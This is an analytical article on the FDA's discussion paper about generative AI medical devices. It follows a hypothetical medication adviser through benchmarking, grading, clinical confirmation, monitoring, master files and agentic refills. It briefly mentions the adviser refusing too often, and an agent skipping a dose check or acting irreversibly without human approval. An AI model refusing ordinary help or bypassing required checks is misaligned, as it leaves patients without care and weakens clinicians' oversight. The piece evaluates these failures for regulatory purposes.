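| Safety | Judging uncertainty and deferring to clinicians | The patient asks about a treatment on which guidelines disagree |
| Clinical proficiency | Clinical knowledge | A new prescription is unsafe in pregnancy |
| Clinical proficiency | Gathering and analysing information | The adviser needs to ask about kidney disease before discussing a painkiller |
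| Clinical proficiency | Handling numbers and measurements | The patient types a dose ten times too high |
| Clinical proficiency | Communicating clearly | The patient has trouble reading and has misunderstood the label |
| Generalisability | Giving reliable answers | The same question arrives ten times, then in different words |
| Generalisability | Working for different groups | Patients ask the same question in several dialects |
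| Agentic conduct | Planning and acting safely | The adviser can order refills and must ask the patient before it does |

Refusing too often also counts as a failure, because an adviser that answered every question with "ask your pharmacist" would never give a wrong dose but would be useless.

A single overall score would not show whether the errors come from a few questions or many. If the company runs 300 questions ten times each and the adviser gives a dangerous answer in 30 of the 3,000 runs, the error rate is 1%. The adviser may have failed three questions every time, which suggests a gap in its medical information that the company can find and perhaps fix. Or it may have failed 30 questions once each, so a patient could get a dangerous answer to a question it usually gets right.

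Public benchmarks have further problems. The model may have seen the questions during training, which the FDA calls contamination. Most models may already score so highly that the test can't distinguish between them. The questions may differ from those patients ask, for instance because they come from medical exams and include every relevant fact. The FDA asks whether independent organisations could maintain test sets and carry out some of the assessment. If such an organisation kept its questions secret and used them for many products, reviewers could compare scores between companies, which they can't do when each company writes its own test.

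### The dispute over "competency"

The Chamber objects to the word "competency" because it implies that software has general, human-like ability. It wants companies to show how well a device performs specific tasks, such as gathering information from a patient or recognising when to escalate. These tasks closely resemble the FDA's own elements, which the agency would choose according to a product's intended use, so the dispute is partly about wording.

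The word could still mislead people. A medical licence lets a doctor treat a wide range of problems, including ones the licensing exams didn't cover, while an FDA authorisation covers only a stated use. An adviser that passed tests on blood thinners would not be authorised to advise on chemotherapy, but a patient who read that it had "demonstrated clinical competency" might think it was.

Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the FDA's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties and expect confusion between regulators, since state boards license American doctors while the FDA regulates products. The FDA has already authorised IDx-DR, software that performs one narrow duty, as a device. Its authority is less clear over software that takes a history, diagnoses and prescribes, because that combination looks more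 like practising medicine than using an instrument.

Lenz makes the more practical criticism that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially verification and validation, which device companies already do. She says the new names may cause confusion when a company has to document everything in its quality system. A company must also write requirements for its product before it can derive pass marks from them, and she criticizes the FDA for not discussing how to do this for software whose answers vary. For example, an engineer cannot test whether software "gives safe advice about missed doses" until somebody has decided which answers are safe.

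### Who grades the answers

The FDA suggests that companies write their scoring rules in advance, base them on clinical guidelines or have experts validate them, and use graders who are independent of both the company and the developer of the underlying model. A grader could be a language model if it met the same standard of independence.

Automated grading would make large tests affordable, but the grader's mistakes affect the result. Suppose the adviser gives 10,000 test answers, of which 200 are dangerous. A grader that catches 90% of the dangerous answers and wrongly flags 3% of the safe ones would flag 474, more than twice the true number. The company can correct for this only if it knows how often the grader is wrong.

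Innolitics suggests having people label 1,000 of 10,000 reports and training a language model on those labels to grade the rest. A random sample of 1,000 is too small to check this grader well when the error is rare. In this example, it would contain only about 20 dangerous answers. If the grader caught 18 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate would run from about 70% to 97%. Experts would learn more from a sample with many more dangerous answers, including some the testers wrote deliberately.

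A grader from a different company may also miss the adviser's mistakes, because developers train many language models on much of the same text. If an outdated dosing rule is common online, both models could accept it.

For questions without a single right answer, the FDA suggests that graders compare the answers with either the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians or "a median clinician in practice". The choice could decide whether a product passes. If a typical pharmacist agrees with the panel on 90 of 100 questions and the adviser agrees on 92, the adviser does better than the typical pharmacist but still departs from the consensus on eight questions.

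The median clinician is the more realistic standard for judging whether patients would be better off, provided they could otherwise have asked a clinician. But DHInsights notes that it is unclear how this comparison would fit with legal liability for harm, or whether it would satisfy patients who doubt the software's safety. Errors that look equal in a test can also differ in practice, because one pharmacist's mistaken belief about a drug affects that pharmacist's customers, while the software could repeat the same mistake to everyone who uses it.

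### From stored questions to real patients

Benchmark results may not predict how a device performs in care, so the FDA describes five forms of clinical confirmation. They become more rigorous, and expose patients to more risk, from first to last. For the medication adviser, they might look like this:

1. **Retrospective evaluation:** the company runs the adviser on questions that patients sent to a pharmacy last year.
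2. **Shadow deployment:** the adviser drafts answers to new questions as they arrive, but patients see only the pharmacist's replies.
3. **Standardised patient interactions:** trained actors play patients and talk to the adviser.
4. **Clinician adjudication:** clinicians judge how the adviser handled real cases, perhaps without knowing which answers came from software.
5. **Prospective study:** patients use the adviser while researchers follow what happens, possibly in a randomised trial.

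The first two work better for software that gives one answer than for software that holds a conversation. If the adviser would have asked about kidney disease and the pharmacist didn't, nobody knows how the patient would have replied, so the test can cover only the adviser's next message. Actors can answer any question, but they work from a prepared description of a patient, while real patients forget things, describe symptoms vaguely and mention the important detail last.

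Only a prospective study would show what patients do with the advice. An adviser could correctly tell a patient to skip a missed tablet, and the patient could still take two. The FDA says a prospective study might not be necessary in every case. Retrospective testing may well be enough for questions about what a tablet is for, but the company should expect to need a prospective study for questions about missed doses of blood thinners. The company could start by having a pharmacist approve each answer before the patient sees it, and remove that check only if the results were good.

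The FDA acknowledges that companies may not be able to base the sample sizes for these studies on a single measure of effectiveness, as is usual, and asks how they should choose them. The Chamber wants examples of when shadow deployment would provide enough evidence. Lenz considers the methods reasonable because they are already used for other types of device, and agrees that sample size and statistics will be the hard part.

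### Accepting more uncertainty before release

The paper's most consequential question may be whether the FDA should accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks if the company monitors it more closely after release. The FDA already makes a similar trade-off for a few products in the TEMPO pilot. It describes three kinds of monitoring: repeating the benchmark tests at intervals, having independent clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and watching for drift in the inputs, the model or its performance. It also asks whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could do some of this work, while recognising that these agents would also need testing.

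Innolitics strongly supports the trade. It argues that a premarket study tests one version of a product in one group of patients, months before launch, and that the study's cost can bankrupt a company before it has any revenue. Monitoring continues for as long as the product is on sale and can catch failures that nobody predicted.

This argument holds for failures that a study could not have found, such as a problem with a later version of the model. It is much weaker for failures that a few hundred well-chosen test questions would have revealed, because the first patients would be exposed to them instead. The trade is also easier to accept at the lower end of the grid. Monitoring cannot help a patient who has already bled to death because of the adviser's advice, but if the adviser describes a tablet's purpose badly, the company can correct it the following week.

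Monitoring also has to cover enough conversations to detect a problem. If the adviser holds 50,000 conversations a month and gives dangerous advice in 0.5% of them, 250 patients a month receive it. Clinicians who read 500 randomly chosen conversations would have about an 8% chance of finding no dangerous advice. They would need to read roughly 2,000 to have an 80% chance of noticing within a month that the rate had doubled to 1%. A company could reduce the work by having software select suspicious conversations, but it would still need a random sample to find the errors that the software misses.

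The FDA's guidance on weighing benefits and risks in De Novo and PMA decisions already allows this kind of trade, letting data collected after release settle some remaining questions about effectiveness. In Lenz's experience, the agency has been reluctant to use that option. She thinks the ideas on monitoring may require new legal powers. She also thinks the quality system regulation may need updating, because it calls for further verification when a company changes a design, but a generative device's performance may drift without a design change.

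Industry would also have to accept the kind of obligations it resisted when the FDA asked about monitoring in 2025. If companies could test less before release without taking on new duties afterwards, the FDA would accept more uncertainty and get nothing in return.

The agency also asks how manufacturers, clinicians, hospitals and professional societies should share the monitoring. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that health care providers want developers to be responsible for safety and performance because developers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools. For the medication adviser, "developer" could mean either the company that sells it or the company that supplies the model. The seller is the better choice for the overall duty because it decides what the product is for and can withdraw it, but it can't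 explain a failure inside a model it has never been able to examine.

### Master files and supplier updates

The FDA suggests voluntary master files for foundation models to help with that problem. An existing programme lets a supplier give the agency confidential information that a device company can cite in its own submission with the supplier's permission. A file on a foundation model could cover its architecture, the origin of its training data, known ways it fails, results on health benchmarks and in subgroups, safety filters, and a commitment to announce updates.

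A master file would not authorise the model for any medical use. The device company would still have to prove that its own product is safe and effective (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026).

If ten companies built devices on one model, the supplier could describe it to the FDA once instead of answering ten sets of questions. But because that information would be confidential, FDA reviewers might know that the model often miscalculates doses for people with kidney disease, while a company using it to build a medication adviser doesn't. Reviewers would need a way to request a test for this error without revealing the supplier's confidential information. A summary of the model for device companies would be more useful, since they could look for the problem before they designed the product.

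Suppliers may also have little reason to take part. The FDA refers to their "limited incentive to disclose" and asks what would make a voluntary file useful. A supplier that earns most of its money from general business customers may see a master file as extra work that draws a regulator's attention. Innolitics hopes that suppliers will compete for medical customers by offering this information. That is plausible for a supplier that wants to enter health care, but less so for one that device companies already depend on.

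A file also becomes outdated when the supplier changes the model. The FDA asks how device companies should detect such changes and which ones it should review. The options it is considering range from having the company record the change in its own quality system to requiring FDA authorisation before the change takes effect. The company could rerun the original benchmark tests on the new version and compare the results. A predetermined change control plan might cover some updates, but a company can hardly describe in advance a model that its supplier has not yet built.

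The company behind the medication adviser could ask for a contract that guarantees advance notice of changes and lets it keep using the old version for a set time. It could also run a few hundred test questions every night to detect changes the supplier hadn't announced. When a new version arrived, the company would need to compare results by subject as well as overall. Suppose 5% of its test questions concern blood thinners. If safe answers on that subject fell from 98% to 88%, the overall score would fall by only half a percentage point, and a slight improvement elsewhere would hide the drop.

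If the new version failed, the company could stay with the old one until the supplier withdrew it. After that, it would have to fix the product, switch to another model or stop selling the adviser, and the master file would not help with any of these.

### Software that acts in several steps

The FDA asks separately about agentic AI systems, which plan and carry out multistep tasks and may use other software as tools. Many of their health care uses, such as coordinating appointments or contacting patients, may fall outside device law. An agent is more likely to be a device if it controls another medical device or takes a clinically significant action. The FDA proposes no separate rules for such devices.

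If the medication adviser could also manage prescriptions, it might read a patient's record, detect that a drug was running out, check the dose, send a request to the pharmacy and update the patient's schedule. If each of these five steps were correct 98% of the time and errors were independent, the whole task would be correct only about 90% of the time. An early mistake could also affect later steps. If the adviser read an old dose from the record, it could order the wrong tablets even if it did every later step correctly.

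Testing only the final result could miss this, since an agent may reach the right result unsafely, for instance by skipping the dose check when the dose happened to be correct. The FDA's agentic element therefore also covers the process. Testers would check whether the agent recognises when a tool returns an error, stays within set limits and stops for a person's approval before doing something irreversible.

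Approval helps only if the person has the time and information to refuse. A doctor who receives 80 refill requests at the end of the day, each with an "approve" button, may not be supervising the agent in practice. On the FDA's grid, this product would count as supervised action, one step below full autonomy. A prospective study should measure how often doctors catch errors researchers plant in the requests. If doctors rarely catch them, the company should have to test the product as though it were autonomous.

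### Steps since the comment period

Those who commented by the October deadline included patients, health care providers and device companies, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026). As of early December 2026, the FDA does not appear to have issued a revised proposal or draft guidance on generative AI devices. A health department spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA intends to use the discussion paper to inform future guidance.

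Covington thinks formal policy on generative AI could be months or years away. For comparison, final guidance on change plans came more than five years after the FDA's 2019 discussion paper.

In the meantime, the FDA could make policy through individual decisions, as it did with change plans. If it grants De Novo classification to a generative device before it finishes any guidance, the special controls would bind makers of later devices of the same type. A company with a therapy agent or software that drafts reports could therefore help set the first binding requirements for generative AI devices, through a review that the public would see only after the decision.
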